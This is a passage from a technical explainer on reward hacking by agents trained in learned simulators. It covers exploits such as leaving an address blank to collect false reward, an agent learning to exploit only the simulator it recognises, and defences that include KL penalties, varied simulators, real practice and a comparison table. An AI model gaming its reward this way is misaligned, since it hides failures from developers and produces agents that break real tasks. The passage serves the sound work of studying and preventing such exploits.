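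*LOGIGEN* deliberately produces refusals. Zeng and colleagues argue that data built from successful sequences of tool calls contain too few cases in which a rule blocks an action. They write the rules into the database, which rejects any change that breaks them, and they start tasks close to a limit, such as when a customer has already used all but one of the permitted coupons. This works only for rules the developer knows.

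Some of DreamGym's agents finish their training in the real environment, where an exploit earns no reward if the real checker catches it. But if the agent leaves the address blank in every attempt, every real order fails and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Training in the real environment therefore has to begin while the agent still sometimes behaves correctly.

### Varying the simulator and restraining the agent

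A developer can also make exploits less dependable by adding randomness, which helped the Doom agent and probably the customer-service agent. Training in several different simulators has a similar effect. In PETS, a shortcut that worked in only one of five simulators was worth little on average. But this protection depends on the agent not recognising which simulator it is in. If one simulator always orders its menus differently, the agent can learn to leave the address blank only there.

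Another approach is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. A common way is to subtract a penalty for the difference between the new policy π and a reference policy:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, grows as the new policy favours actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Suppose the reference policy leaves the address blank once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always leaves it blank, but is otherwise the same, has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If legitimate attempts succeed half the time and the exploit always earns a reward of 1, the exploit raises the average reward by 0.5. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.35, which is less than the gain, so training still favours the exploit. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, which is enough to discourage the exploit,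 but it would also discourage a useful new skill that was just as rare and had the same benefit.

The robot experiments show this trade-off. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with BRAC-v, which has no simulator and penalises differences from the policy that made the recordings. BRAC-v did better on recordings from a single half-trained policy, averaging 53.0 to MOPO's 29.4. MOPO did better on recordings from the whole course of a policy's training, which contain more varied behaviour, averaging 53.2 to BRAC-v's 15.9. The methods differ in more than the limit, so it may not explain the whole gap in scores.

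The clipping in DynaWeb's training is a weaker restraint because it limits each update separately. If each update makes an action 5% more likely, the action is about 130 times as likely after 100 updates.

### Comparing the defences

| Method | What it needs | What it costs in exploration | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for uncertainty | Several simulators and a useful measure of disagreement | The agent avoids real shortcuts that the recordings missed | Mistakes that all the simulators share |
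| Ending uncertain rollouts | The same, plus a threshold | The agent never practises beyond an uncertain page | Shared mistakes and disagreement below the threshold |
| Lower values for unfamiliar actions | A critic and real recordings | Unfamiliar actions look worse, including good ones | False rewards for familiar actions |
| Hostile simulator | Retraining the simulator against the agent | The agent avoids anything that might go badly | Errors that are in the recordings too |
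| Real expert rollouts | Recordings of successful attempts | The agent stays closer to the expert's habits | Exploits that earn as much as the expert does |
| Retrieval of real steps | Recordings that the simulator can search | Little | Pages and refusals that nobody has recorded |
| Retraining the simulator | Repeated access to the real environment | Little | Errors since the last update, and failures if the team discards them |
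| Real practice at the end | Safe actions, resets and a reliable checker | Real attempts limit how much the agent can try | Exploits that the agent now uses every time |
| Varied simulators | Simulators with different errors | Learning may be slower | Shared mistakes, and simulators that the agent can recognise |
| Limit on policy change | A good reference policy | New skills become as costly as exploits | Exploits that the reference policy already uses |

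The methods in the first two rows detect uncertainty, so they miss any mistake that every simulator makes with high confidence. Developers need real evidence to find such a mistake, and a refused order is more useful than another successful one. The team could replay a sample of the rewarded rollouts in a real copy of the shop and add the refusals this produces to the simulator's training data.

Many of these defences also do nothing about a lenient judge. Where a database exists, using a program to check its final state is safer than adding more judges, because judges can share a mistake, just as simulators can.
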